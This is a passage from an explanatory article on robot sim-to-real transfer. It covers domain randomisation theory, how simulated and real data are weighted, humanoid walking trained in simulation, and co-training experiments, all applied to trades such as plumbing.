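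For the √H cases, a job 100 times as long can lose about ten times as many points, so the share of the score at risk falls to a tenth. In the simulation lemma, by contrast, a longer job only makes the guarantee worse. The results differ because a robot trained on many worlds can find out which one it is in and adapt. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in general, no policy can guarantee a gap that grows more slowly than √H, because telling similar worlds apart takes time. These results are about long-running work. A single repair worth one point at the end can't lose more than one point, so a bound of several points is uninformative.

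A policy needs memory to find out which conditions it is working in. Suppose all the nuts in a building have either normal or reversed threads, and the camera can't tell which. A policy that sees only the current image has no record of the direction it just tried, so to work in both kinds of building it has to guess each time, and about half its attempts fail. A policy with memory wastes at most one attempt and then turns every nut the right way. Chen and colleagues note that successful systems, including the robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulation in 2018, used networks that carry information from one step to the next.

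The proof shows that a randomised policy can do badly in a rare world. A cautious policy could first run a few tests to identify the world and then do whatever is best there. If C is the largest gap, in any world, between the cautious policy's score and the best possible score, then the randomised policy's average gap is at most C, because it has the highest average score. No gap is negative, so with M equally likely worlds the randomised policy's gap in any one of them is at most M × C. If the real world is one of 1,000, such as the one with a seized nut, the gap there could be as large as 1,000 × C, because a rare failure barely lowers the average.

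When settings are continuous, the chance of drawing a simulated world close to the real one replaces 1/M. For example, suppose the friction number K of a threaded joint is drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 0.4, and a policy performs about equally well whenever K is within 0.01 of the true value. One draw in 15 is that close. If five independent settings each have the same 1 in 15 chance of being close enough, only one draw in about 760,000 is close on all five, and the bound becomes useless. Training often works better than the bound guarantees, but the arithmetic shows a drawback of very wide ranges, which is that they make draws close to the real world rarer.

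### Corroded threads and drilled holes

Chen and colleagues did not study the trades, so the two cases here illustrate their assumptions and are not results from the paper.

Suppose an engineer varies K between 0.1 and 0.4, but the real nut has rusted onto its pipe, and turning it twists the pipe. No value of K makes a rigid simulated pipe twist, so the real world is outside the family and the guarantee no longer applies. Muratore and colleagues trace simulator errors to omitted physical effects, badly estimated values and the approximations of numerical solvers. Randomising friction and mass directly addresses only the badly estimated values.

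Some engineers partly compensate for effects missing from a simulation by applying random forces to the simulated objects at every step, so that the policy learns to cope with unexpected pushes and resistance. Muratore and colleagues also describe Jakobi's much bolder 1997 hypothesis that a controller which works reliably under enough simulated noise will transfer however inaccurate the simulation is. Random resistance might well prepare a robot for a nut that sticks a little, but it seems unlikely to teach the robot to hold the pipe with a second wrench if no simulated pipe ever turns.

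Recovery is a harder problem. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by noting that a robot arm can move from one position to another in roughly constant time, but the arm can't restore a wall it has drilled into. Suppose a cable runs behind the plaster to the left or right of a mark, and the robot has to drill on one side. Someone who knew where the cable was would always choose correctly, but a robot trained equally on both kinds of wall can only guess, and if it hits the cable, it loses every remaining point. Memory doesn't help, because the action that reveals the cable also ruins the job.

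Plumbers and electricians handle this by checking before they commit. They use a cable detector, measure twice, or fit the parts together dry before gluing them. A robot could do the same if its simulator includes the detector and its false readings. Some mistakes that seem permanent can also be undone with extra work. A plumber who cuts a pipe too short can fetch another length from the van and return to the starting situation. Theory therefore gives more reason to be optimistic about transfer for tightening fittings and swapping sockets than for drilling through tiles or gluing plastic pipe, where the joint sets for good.

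### Fitting the randomisation to recordings

Uniform randomisation ignores any real data that engineers already have. *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) analyses an alternative that starts with a fixed set of recordings from the real system. Each step records the situation, the action and what happened next. Software then looks for the distribution of simulator settings that makes the recorded results most likely, and training uses simulations drawn from that distribution.

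They prove that, with enough recordings and under certain conditions, the fitted distribution approaches the true settings and its spread shrinks to zero. The improvement over uniform randomisation comes from the factor M in the argument above. Uniform training gives the real world only 1/M of the weight, but once the fitted distribution gives it at least half, the gap is at most 2C, however many candidates there were at the start.

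| Finite family of M worlds | Bound for uniform randomisation | Bound for fitted randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair distinguishable | M³ log(MH) | M² log(MH) |
| Some nearly identical | √(M³ H log(MH)) | √(M H log(MH)) |

Both bounds are smaller by a factor of M, which would be 100 for 100 candidate friction values. (Fickinger and colleagues also tightened the 2021 analysis, which is why the first row contains log(MH) where Chen and colleagues had a cube.)

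One condition is that only the true settings fit the data. If the recordings show a robot picking up nuts but never turning one, almost any thread friction fits them equally well. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in such cases the method narrows the settings only to the set that fits the recordings equally well. Ten minutes of recorded tightening could improve the simulator's model of a joint more than 100 hours of recordings of carrying parts.

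With limited data, the fitted spread may also collapse around a wrong value, so the researchers add a bonus for keeping it wide. They tested this on a simulated lifting task in which the software had to recover four masses, the largest about 167 kg. With 20 recordings, the existing method was off by a combined 6.19 kg and the new version by 1.44 kg. With 40 recordings, the errors were 3.35 and 2.28 kg, so the new version's advantage shrank and its own error grew. This was one small test that covered only masses and didn't use a real robot.

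If no simulator setting can reproduce the real system, the bound from Fickinger and colleagues includes a penalty proportional to H² times the largest remaining one-step error. The maximum total score is H, so the penalty as a share of that maximum grows with the length of the job, as in the simulation lemma. For the rusted nut, where the simulator is completely wrong about what happens when the wrench turns, the penalty exceeds the maximum score.

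### What simulated data is worth beside real data

Engineers can also add real recordings to simulated training data. The benefit depends on a trade-off between two kinds of error, which an example with a single measured quantity can show. Suppose a robot needs to know the torque at which a type of fitting seals. Real readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation σ of 4 newton-metres (N·m). The simulator can produce any number of readings, but their average is off by b = 1 N·m.

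Averaging more real readings reduces the scatter, and the expected squared error after n of them is σ²/n. No amount of simulated data removes the offset b. Now give the simulated average a weight α and the real average a weight 1 − α. The expected squared error is

α²b² + (1 − α)²σ²/n

The first term is the bias taken over from the simulator, and the second is the remaining scatter, or variance. Choosing the α that makes the sum smallest gives

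1 / error = n/σ² + 1/b²

This equals the error from n + σ²/b² real readings. Adding unlimited simulated data therefore reduces the error as much as adding a fixed number of real readings, 16 in this example, however many the robot already has.

| Real readings | Typical error, real data only | Typical error with unlimited simulated data | Best weight on simulated data | Equivalent real readings |
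|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 N·m | 0.89 N·m | 80% | 20 |
| 16 | 1.00 N·m | 0.71 N·m | 50% | 32 |
| 64 | 0.50 N·m | 0.45 N·m | 20% | 80 |
| 400 | 0.20 N·m | 0.20 N·m | 4% | 416 |

Adding 16 readings to a stock of four makes it five times as large, but adding them to a stock of 400 increases it by only 4%. The benefit also levels off as the amount of simulated data grows. If simulated readings scatter as much as real ones, 16 of them are worth 8 real readings, 160 are worth about 14.5 and 1,600 about 15.8. After that, only a better simulator can add much more. Halving the offset b to 0.5 N·m raises the maximum from 16 real readings to 64.

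Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, derive a general version of this result and warn against simply pooling the two kinds of data. If 1,000 simulated readings are added to the robot's 64 real ones and all count equally, the simulated readings outweigh the real ones and the typical error rises from 0.50 to 0.95 N·m. With the best weight, extra data never hurts in this model, but badly biased data adds very little. With an offset of 20 N·m, unlimited simulated data is worth 0.04 of a real reading.

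Robot co-training uses the same kind of weighting. Engineers train one policy on simulated and real demonstrations together, in a chosen proportion. Dong and colleagues minimise α times the error on simulated demonstrations plus (1 − α) times the error on real ones, where α is the chance that a training example comes from simulation. They set α slightly below 1. In the torque example, too, a high α is better when real data is very scarce, and a lower one is better as real data accumulates.

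A policy has millions of adjustable numbers instead of one, so the exact figures won't apply to it. Jain and colleagues propose an approximate formula for such models. It predicts a model's error after training on any mixture of real and substitute data, based on how the model performs when trained on each source alone. A developer could use it to estimate how much simulated data to generate, and how heavily to weight it, before paying for all of it. The formula fit their results reasonably well for models that classify film reviews, with reviews from other sites as the substitute data. They also tested mixtures of image data and of cancer records, but not of robot data.

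Robots add a complication because the policy has to recognise that a simulated sink and a real one require the same movements. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) therefore examines how the policy's internal representations of simulated and real scenes align, and the effect of reweighting the data.

The value of simulation can also differ within a single job, because the ceiling σ²/b² depends on the simulator's bias at each step. Unlimited simulation is worth 100 real recordings where the bias is a tenth of the scatter in real data, as it might be for reaching into the cabinet, but only one where the bias is as large as the scatter, as it might be for the last quarter-turn of the nut.

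## Walking, which robots learn almost wholly in simulation

A plumbing robot can learn to walk to the cabinet it will work on with almost no recordings of real robots. Practically every company that builds humanoid robots now teaches them to walk in a simulator, according to Understanding AI. Walking is the strongest evidence that simulated practice can replace real data, and the reasons it works help predict which other parts of trade work robots could learn this way.

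### The training loop

Engineers run thousands of copies of the robot in a simulator at once. Each copy receives a command, such as walking forward at one metre per second, and the policy sets new targets for its joints, often 50 times a second. A copy that falls starts again. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy towards the actions that earned the most reward across all the copies. If 4,096 copies run in real time, they gain almost six months of combined practice in an hour.

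Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, list a fairly typical set of rewards for a controller they built at the robotics company Skild AI. The main one pays the robot for moving as commanded and has the form

r = exp(−|v − v*|² / s)

Here v is the robot's horizontal velocity, v* the commanded velocity, and s a number that sets how strict the score is. If s is 0.25 and the command is one metre per second, standing still scores 0.02, half speed scores 0.37 and 0.9 metres per second scores 0.96. A clumsy shuffle scores better than standing still, which gives the policy something to improve on. The robot also gains a point at every step for not having fallen, and loses points for bouncing, tilting, jerking its joints or using a lot of torque.

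Domain randomisation gives each simulated copy of the robot slightly different physics, such as a heavier torso, weaker motors or a more slippery floor, and the simulator pushes some of the copies as they walk. Engineers then load the trained policy onto a real robot and run it with no further training, which roboticists call *zero-shot transfer*.

### What Figure and Skild demonstrated

Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, published its method in March 2025 as *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*. It simulated thousands of Figure 02 robots on varied terrain, with trips, slips and shoves, and collected years of practice in a few hours. Reinforcement learning alone can produce an ungainly walk, so Figure also rewarded the simulated robots for resembling recorded human walking, including the heel strike and arm swing. On the real robot, a fast control loop corrects each motor's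 torque roughly a thousand times a second to compensate for errors in the simulated motors. Ten robots walked using the same neural network without individual tuning.

The company gave no fall rate, but independent work supports the general claim. In the peer-reviewed study *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Radosavovic and colleagues trained a controller for the humanoid robot Digit in simulation, then used it without retraining to walk the robot over various outdoor terrains.

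Figure's 2025 controller sensed only the robot's own body, and stairs and ramps still required hand-tuned modes and an operator. In April 2026 Figure added input from the head cameras and trained the controller on thousands of random simulated terrains. The robot then climbed real stairs using the same network, with no real-world training. In August the company's chief executive released a video of a Figure 03 robot climbing a short ladder. TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) points out that Figure did not disclose success rates, test conditions, or how the robot performs when carrying equipment.

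Skild AI trained one controller on 100,000 simulated bodies with two legs, four legs or wheels, leaving out the commercial robots it planned to test. *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) puts the total at 1,000 years of simulated time, or under four days per body. Engineers then cut the lower legs off a real four-legged robot. It stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began moving forward with large swings of its thighs. With a controller trained only for that robot, it flipped over.

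The Skild controller can adapt because its memory holds up to about 18 seconds of what it sensed and did, including earlier falls. In one test the engineers started a four-legged robot upright on its hind legs, which have no ankle motors. It fell on the first attempt and walked steadily on the third. The theory of domain randomisation predicts this benefit of memory.

The real-robot evidence is demonstrations, with no counted trials. In simulation, Liu and colleagues scored the controller on ten commercial robots it had never trained on. It averaged 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal, compared with 0.99 for controllers trained on each robot separately. Training it took about 500 times as much computing as training one specialist controller.

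### Why walking transfers so well

A walking simulator mainly has to model the robot's own body accurately. The robot's maker designed that body and can measure it, and it is the same at every work site. Engineers can therefore track down the remaining errors one at a time. For example, Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, calculated joint settings from the inertia of the motors and penalised knee movements that relied on more torque than the real motors can deliver. Skild's results suggest that a wide enough range of simulated bodies can partly replace such measurements.

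Contact with the ground is also simple. A foot presses on a surface that is usually hard and still, so a rough friction value is often enough, and randomisation can cover the uncertainty. A nut, by contrast, turns, binds and deforms as the robot works on it.

Walking also gives the policy frequent chances to correct its errors. A robot that slips a little can put its next foot somewhere else, so errors don't have to accumulate as they do in the worst case of the simulation lemma. This mostly satisfies the theorists' assumption that the robot can recover. Falls in the simulator do no damage, so the policy can practise recovering from them many thousands of times.

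### Hammering in 2017

Driving a nail lacks most of these advantages. The hammering experiment mentioned earlier was one of four tasks in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017). A simulated hand with 24 joints picked up a hammer and drove a nail fully into a board. The policy received the exact position of every object, which is easier than having to locate them by sight.

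The experiment compared three training methods. The first rewarded the policy only for finishing the task. The second, *reward shaping*, also rewarded intermediate steps such as picking up the hammer. The third had the policy imitate 25 demonstrations before practising with only the reward for finishing.

| Task | Reward for finishing only | Shaped reward | 25 demonstrations, then reward for finishing |
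|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering a nail | Never learned | 50 hours | 6.1 hours |
| Opening a latched door | Never learned | 16.2 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Moving a ball to a target | Never learned | 98 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Turning a pen in the hand | 322 hours | 96 hours | 3.3 hours |

The hours are simulated robot time until the policy succeeded in 90% of attempts. People wearing a sensor glove and a virtual reality headset supplied the demonstrations for every task except turning the pen, which was too difficult to demonstrate without a sense of touch. For that task, Rajeswaran and colleagues used demonstrations from a policy that had already learned it through long training.

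The main difference from walking, shown in the first column, is that a hand moving at random practically never earns its first reward. Shaping the reward solves that problem but takes a lot of work. In the brick-stacking experiments of *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), a reward for success alone also failed on the full task. An extra reward for grasping taught the robot to grasp, but very slowly, and the researchers found that a small mistake in a shaped reward could stop learning altogether.

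Accounts differ on why the policy trained with a shaped reward held the hammer so awkwardly. Understanding AI attributes the grip partly to the simulator's imperfect friction and doubts that it would work on a real hammer. Rajeswaran and colleagues instead attribute it to the difficulty of turning a person's sense of how to hammer into a formula. They never ran the policies on a real hand, so their experiment can't show which explanation is right.

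Demonstrations alone weren't enough either. A policy that only imitated them could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail, and the rest of the skill came from simulated practice.

### What has changed since

Simulated practice is now so fast that the difference between 50 hours and six matters much less. With 4,096 copies running at the speed of real time, a simulator could collect 50 hours of experience in 44 seconds, not counting the time to update the policy. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports training a full-body walking policy in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, with random physics, rough terrain and pushes. Extra copies help much less in the cases marked "never learned" in the table, because thousands of simulated hands moving at random still rarely drive a nail.

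Recorded human movement has also replaced much of the reward shaping. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, published in January 2026, describes a whole-body controller trained without separate rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching. The controller instead learned to follow more than 1,000 hours of human motion in over 200,000 parallel simulations, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. People supplied the motion data through their own movements and didn't have to steer a robot.

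In *LadderMan*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to climb ladders using a recording of one person climbing one ladder. Ordinary imitation taught the simulated robot to climb only that ladder, so they relaxed the requirement to copy the upper body and added rewards for putting hands and feet on the right rungs. The robot could then learn ladders with other angles and spacings. A 1.3-metre Unitree G1 humanoid was tested on three real ladders and succeeded in nine, six and seven of its ten attempts on each. It took about 3.4 seconds per rung, against 3.2 for two people the researchers timed. A version that only imitated the simulated experts, without further reinforcement learning, succeeded in two of 30 attempts.

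Researchers at ETH Zurich went further in *Humanoid Mobility via Attention-based Contacts* (2026), with all sensing and computing on board a real G1. Their system chooses where the robot puts its hands, feet, elbows, knees and pelvis, and a second controller moves the body to reach those places. Training began from 13.2 minutes of human motion. The headline of UA.NEWS's *Swiss researchers have taught a humanoid robot to climb ladders* gives a success rate of over 90%, but the figure, 92.5%, is an average over eight simulated obstacle courses. In demonstrations, the real robot climbed ladders, crossed rocks and got up after falls.

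Hu and colleagues at Apple have run the broadest real-world test so far. Their software generated 1,000 furnished rooms and used a model trained on human motion to move a simulated humanoid through them. This produced 300 hours of camera images, instructions and movements in 48 hours on 250 processors. At that rate, matching the 3,553 hours of the largest open collection of teleoperated recordings would take about 24 days, although Apple's data covers walking, sitting and pushing but no work with the fingers. In simulated tests of sitting on a chair, success rose from 43% after training in one room to 81% with 100 rooms, but only to 84% with 1,000.

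The G1 then carried out six kinds of movement in six real homes that nobody had scanned, and succeeded in 91% of 360 trials. The success rate in simulation was also 91%.

Reward shaping became necessary again once the robot had to move something. Hu and colleagues found that imitating human poses was not enough for pushing a box, because the robot could adopt a perfect pushing posture without moving the box. They had to add rewards for bringing the hands close to the box and for moving it correctly. A person also has to write the instructions and key poses for every new skill. For hammering, the reward would have to track the nail, and the simulator would have to model the nail's resistance accurately.

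### Which trade skills resemble walking

Getting to the place where the work is done has most of the features that make walking well suited to learning in simulation. Results on real robots are already good, though mostly not good enough for unsupervised work.

| Ability | Result on a real robot | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing stairs | Climbed with no real-world training (Figure) | A success rate |
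| Climbing a leaning ladder | 22 of 30 attempts (Zhao and colleagues) | Vertical ladders |
| Stepping through a half-open door | 93% of 60 trials (Hu and colleagues) | Opening a closed door |
| Crawling under an obstacle | 90% of 60 trials (Hu and colleagues) | Doing repair work once there |
| Pushing a box | 88% of 60 trials (Hu and colleagues) | Heavy or awkward loads |

Carrying probably belongs with these abilities, because a toolbox mostly changes the robot's weight and balance, and randomisation can cover both. Skild's controller adjusted its gait when engineers attached extra mass. NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* puts the limit for added mass at 1.5 times the robot's body weight, but NVIDIA is presenting Skild as a partner and gives no test conditions. Figure's humanoid walked across a kitchen with dishes in its hands during a four-minute run. Carrying a long pipe in a stairwell would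 be harder, because the robot would also have to keep the far end off the walls.

Reliability over a whole visit is a bigger problem. If reaching a boiler took ten movements, each with a 91% chance of success, a robot that couldn't retry would arrive 39% of the time. When Hu and colleagues chained two or three skills, the real robot completed 70% of 30 trials. Several failures began when the robot finished crouching with its head turned away from the box, and it never found the box again. A robot can often look around or try again, so more practice in simulation could plausibly fix this kind of error.

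Tightening, drilling and cutting lack most of the advantages that walking has for training in simulation. The robot's body is still well modelled, but success depends on a fitting or a wall that nobody has measured. Partial progress is harder to score, because a nut can turn even when it is cross-threaded. Some errors are also permanent. Hu and colleagues report that their system performs worse on contact-rich tasks, which depend on the forces between touching parts, because it has no sense of touch. Skild's chief executive nevertheless expects training with enough simulated variety to carry over to manual work.

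The ladder experiments combined both kinds of skill. After the robot climbed the ladder, a policy trained in simulation kept its legs balanced on the rungs while a person wearing a virtual reality headset controlled its arms to replace a light bulb.

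## Experiments that mix simulated and real demonstrations

For manual tasks, researchers often use co-training, which trains one policy on both simulated and real demonstrations. Experiments with co-training measure fairly directly how much simulation can reduce the need for real demonstrations.

### The formula

Imitation learning adjusts a policy to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how far its predicted movements are from the recorded ones. Co-training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

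L(θ) = α · L<sub>sim</sub>(θ) + (1 − α) · L<sub>real</sub>(θ)

As before, θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers. L<sub>sim</sub> and L<sub>real</sub> are the average losses on simulated and real demonstrations. The weight α is the chance that a training example comes from simulation, and it runs from 0 (real data only) to 1 (simulated data only). *OpenViTac* (2026) applies the same formula to policies that use touch sensing.

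The weight of each demonstration also depends on the size of the two sets. With 50 real demonstrations, 2,000 simulated ones of similar length and α at 0.5, each real demonstration counts 40 times as much as a simulated one. Pooling the two sets without reweighting corresponds to an α of about 0.976.

### Pushing a T-shaped block

In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied a single task in depth. A robot arm uses a rod to push a T-shaped block across a table to a target position and angle. The policy receives images of the table from two cameras and controls only where the rod goes. A person recorded the real demonstrations by teleoperation, and a planning program generated the simulated ones.

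The researchers combined 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones and tried several relative weights for the two. They tested each policy on the real robot from the same 20 starting positions.

| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes for the best co-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | No room to improve |

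With 10 or 50 real demonstrations, adding simulated data helped at every weight. Wei and colleagues estimate that similar gains without simulation would have required several times as many real demonstrations. With 150, co-training made the results slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

With only 20 trials, a policy that succeeds 14 times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The table also shows only the best weight and the best saved version of each policy, which makes co-training look slightly better than it is. Even so, the rise from 2 successes to 14 is unlikely to be due to chance.

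Success fell almost abruptly as the share of real data in training approached zero, so even a small amount of real data was valuable. Mixing simulated and real data also worked better than training on simulated data first and real data afterwards.

### Why the gains level off

To test more policies, Wei and colleagues replaced the real world with a second simulator with different lighting, shadows and physics. They ran 200 trials per policy and used up to 4,000 demonstrations from the first simulator. Success rose with the number of demonstrations from the first simulator, then levelled off. Raising that plateau required more demonstrations from the second simulator.

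To find out why, the researchers looked up the training examples most similar to the movements a co-trained policy made on the real robot. Most were real, even though the simulated examples outnumbered them ten to one. The policy seemed to draw on simulation mainly in situations that the real demonstrations had missed. Once simulation has filled those gaps, more simulated data adds little, and it still doesn't show how the real block slides.

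In the tests with the stand-in world, the error in the predicted movements roughly followed a power law:

error ∝ S<sup>−0.285</sup> · R<sup>−0.587</sup>

S is the number of simulated demonstrations and R is the number from the stand-in world. Doubling S cuts the error by about 18% and doubling R cuts it by about 33%, so quadrupling the simulated data reduces the error about as much as doubling the real data. The exponents apply only to this task, and the error appeared to flatten slightly at the largest values of S.

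### Accurate physics and realistic images

The researchers also used the stand-in world to remove one difference at a time. The first simulator used simplified physics that suits slow pushing. When they generated the demonstrations with the stand-in's own physics instead, the policy did 15.5% better. A pushed block can slip or turn at any moment, so small errors in friction change what the rod should do next. Wei and colleagues expect physics to matter less for tasks with a firm grasp. Shifting the colours in the images did the least harm.

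Simulated images that matched the real ones perfectly helped the policy when the physics matched too, but made it slightly worse when the physics differed. If a nut seals at 20 newton-metres in the simulator and 30 in reality but looks identical in both, the training data contains two answers for the same picture, and the policy can't tell which one applies. It can learn both if the two nuts look a little different. Labelling each example as simulated or real recovered the lost performance.

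Other evidence suggests that the policies retained information about whether an image was simulated or real. A simple classifier using the policies' internal signals could identify simulated images with 100% accuracy right after the image-processing stage, and with 74–93% accuracy at the final layer. Labelling data as simulated or real costs a developer much less than perfecting the graphics, and the savings could go towards measuring friction.

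### Six tasks on two robots

Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, tested the method more broadly, using a robot arm in a kitchen with 50 real demonstrations per task and a humanoid at a table with 20. They added two kinds of simulated data. One came from digital cousins of the tasks, with 10,000 demonstrations for each kitchen task and 1,000 for each humanoid task. The other was a large collection of simulated kitchen work that other or earlier projects had produced without these tasks in mind.

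| Task | Real data only | Real data and both kinds of simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Arm moves an object from counter to sink | 44% | 72% |
| Arm moves an object from counter to cabinet | 38% | 72% |
| Arm closes a cabinet door | 10% | 100% |
| Humanoid moves a cup | 65% | 85% |
| Humanoid puts a milk carton on a shelf | 50% | 80% |
| Humanoid pours a ball from a cup into a bowl | 65% | 90% |
| Average | 45.3% | 83.2% |

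The average gain is 37.9 percentage points, but only about 27 without the door task. Collecting 100 real door demonstrations instead of 50 also raised success from 10% to 80%, so a modest amount of extra recording would have closed most of the gap on that task. Each result comes from 10 to 36 trials and is the best of three saved versions of the policy. The humanoid's scores include half credit for picking up the object without finishing the task.

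Digital cousins alone brought the average to about 81%, and the unrelated simulations alone to about 75%. The simulated movements still have to suit the task. In one test, the humanoid had to put down a cube with its left hand and pick it up with its right. It succeeded 15% of the time with 50 real demonstrations, 30% with 100, and 50% with 50 real and 1,000 simulated ones. When the researchers instead added their older simulations, which showed only one-armed work, the robot tried to use one arm and almost never succeeded. Plumbing often takes two wrenches at once, so many one-handed demonstrations could teach a plumbing robot to use one hand when it needs both.

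Maddukuri and colleagues also varied the amount of simulated data for the cup task, keeping 20 real demonstrations. The policy succeeded 65% of the time with real data alone. Adding 20 simulated demonstrations lowered that to 48%, but success rose to 73% with 100, 85% with 200, 88% with 500 and 95% with 1,000. The best weight on the simulated data was 0.99. With 1,000 simulated demonstrations, that is close to simply pooling the data, though each real demonstration counts about half as much as a simulated one. At higher weights, success fell as low as 60%.

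Unlike Wei and colleagues, they found no benefit from tuning the simulator's physics, as the cup task reached 95% success either way. But success fell to 70% when the simulated camera was 36 cm and 60 degrees out of place. The two findings on physics probably differ because the tasks do. Once a hand has closed around a cup, friction hardly affects the rest of the movement, but it affects a push from start to finish. Tightening a nut is closer to pushing in this respect, because the robot has to judge from the resistance when to stop.

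Tests on real robots also supported the gap-filling explanation. The researchers removed all real demonstrations in which the object started in the middle of the work area, then tested the policies there. Adding simulated demonstrations that covered the middle raised the humanoid's success rate from 43% to 100%, but the arm's only from 11% to 28%.

### What happens inside the policy

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* attributes the success or failure of a mixture to how the policy represents simulated and real scenes internally. Co-training works best when the two sets of representations are close together but still distinguishable. If they are far apart, the policy does not use the simulated examples, and if they coincide, it mixes up movements that suit different physics. In a small artificial model, the degree of alignment explained about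 half of the variation in error, and the weighting of simulated and real data explained about 20%.

The researchers then tested this on real robots with three tasks: fitting a nut over a peg, hanging up a mug and putting a mug away. They used 50 real and about 3,000 simulated demonstrations per task. Policies trained only on real data succeeded in 25 of 90 trials, compared with 46 for ordinary co-training at the best of three weights.

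Their improved method labels each example as real or simulated, as Wei and colleagues did. It also trains the rest of the representation to keep a second network from telling the two apart. This raised the total to 63 of 90. On the nut task, which requires precise alignment but no turning on a thread, the method scored 23 of 30, compared with 11 of 30 using real data alone. The best weight varied by task, so choosing it afterwards makes the totals look somewhat better than a developer could expect.

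### Adding other kinds of data to large models

The largest experiment on co-training provides little evidence about simulated demonstrations. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied large behaviour models, which are policies trained on many tasks at once. The core data was 523 hours of teleoperation, only 45 of them from a simulator. They tried adding images with questions and answers, written descriptions of the robot's movements, recordings of other robots, videos of people, and compressed codes for the robot's own movements.

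The researchers trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real runs. No type of added data made a significant difference on tasks the policies had already trained on. Most types helped with new tasks or changed surroundings, but the compressed movement codes did not. Movement codes extracted from video helped when robot data was scarce, and the benefit shrank as robot data accumulated. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern with simulated data.

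Lin and colleagues also combined the useful types of data in one model and gave it 200 demonstrations of each of three new long tasks. The tasks, such as packing a bag, averaged 13 steps and 93 seconds, and the model completed 90.2% of the work on average. Policies without the added data often failed on precise steps such as putting a cap on a bottle. The broad data reduced the need for task-specific recording but did not remove it, since the demonstrations still took about five hours of recording per task.

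### How many simulated demonstrations replace a real one

The *exchange rate* is the number of simulated demonstrations needed to match one real demonstration. A rate of two means that 200 simulated demonstrations train a policy about as well as 100 real ones.

*High-Fidelity Simulated Data Generation for Real-World Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation Learning* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for stacking one cube on another. The paper's system, RoboSimGS, builds a digital twin from photographs and uses a vision-language model to estimate the objects' density and stiffness. The test used Diffusion Policy, a common imitation learning method that produces movements by gradually refining random noise.

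They also ran eight tasks with smaller amounts of data, including stacking cubes, closing a drawer and wiping a table, with 35 real trials per task. Averaged over the tasks, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 73% of trials with 50 real demonstrations, 64% with 50 simulated ones and 75% with 100 simulated ones, so it again took about two simulated demonstrations to match one real one. Combining 50 real and 50 simulated demonstrations gave 80%.

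The rate also depends on the policy. Physical Intelligence's π0 averaged 61% after training on 50 simulated demonstrations and 54% after training on 50 real ones. The whole difference came from the wiping task, which π0 failed in every trial after training on real demonstrations.

RoboSimGS can generate more than 10,000 demonstrations a day on one consumer graphics card, while a full-time operator can collect about 1,000. If two simulated demonstrations are equivalent to one real one, the card matches about five operators. That advantage shrinks as simulated data accumulates. Under the power law from the block-pushing experiment, one extra real demonstration adds as much as about 2.06 × S/R simulated ones, where S and R are the numbers of simulated and real demonstrations already in the dataset. With 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations, that is 21 simulated ones, and with 50 real and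 2,000 simulated, it is 82.

Newer work with a digital twin suggests a less favourable exchange rate. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 generated demonstrations with 100 teleoperated ones on two tabletop tasks, using two policies. In three of the four cases, the policy trained on generated data succeeded more often, each time by 6.7 percentage points, or one trial out of 15. In those cases, about ten generated demonstrations, or somewhat fewer, therefore matched one real one. In the fourth case, a small policy putting two pieces of fruit on a plate succeeded 6.7% of the time with generated data and 26.7% with teleoperated data, and adding more generated data did not help.

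Generating the data also has a fixed setup time of 36 or 95 minutes, depending on the task, mostly for planning the first 50 movements. Sato and colleagues calculate that generation becomes faster than teleoperation after 73 demonstrations on one task and 168 on the other. The two kinds of demonstration weren't equally useful, though, and the calculation doesn't account for that. But a computer can generate the data overnight without an operator.

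### What changes the exchange rate

Poor physics makes simulated data less useful for tasks where contact matters. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the estimated physical properties in RoboSimGS with implausible defaults, success at wiping fell from 85% to 51%, while success at putting a banana in a box stayed at 60%. Simulating difficult contact can also be slow. In *DexNinja* (2026), one simulated cut through soft material took about ten minutes on a data-centre processor, or about 144 cuts a day. Adding more simulated cuts brought diminishing returns, although the researchers ran only 10 real trials for each amount of data.

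Zhao and colleagues found that simulated demonstrations worked better than real ones when the surroundings changed. They tested policies under new lighting, with clutter and on a table that looked different. The policy trained on 50 real demonstrations never succeeded in any of these conditions, while the one trained on 50 varied simulated demonstrations succeeded 46–51% of the time. A policy trained on both succeeded 54–66% of the time. The real demonstrations all came from much the same setting, so the comparison shows the value of variety more than of simulation itself, though variety is much easier to get in a simulator.

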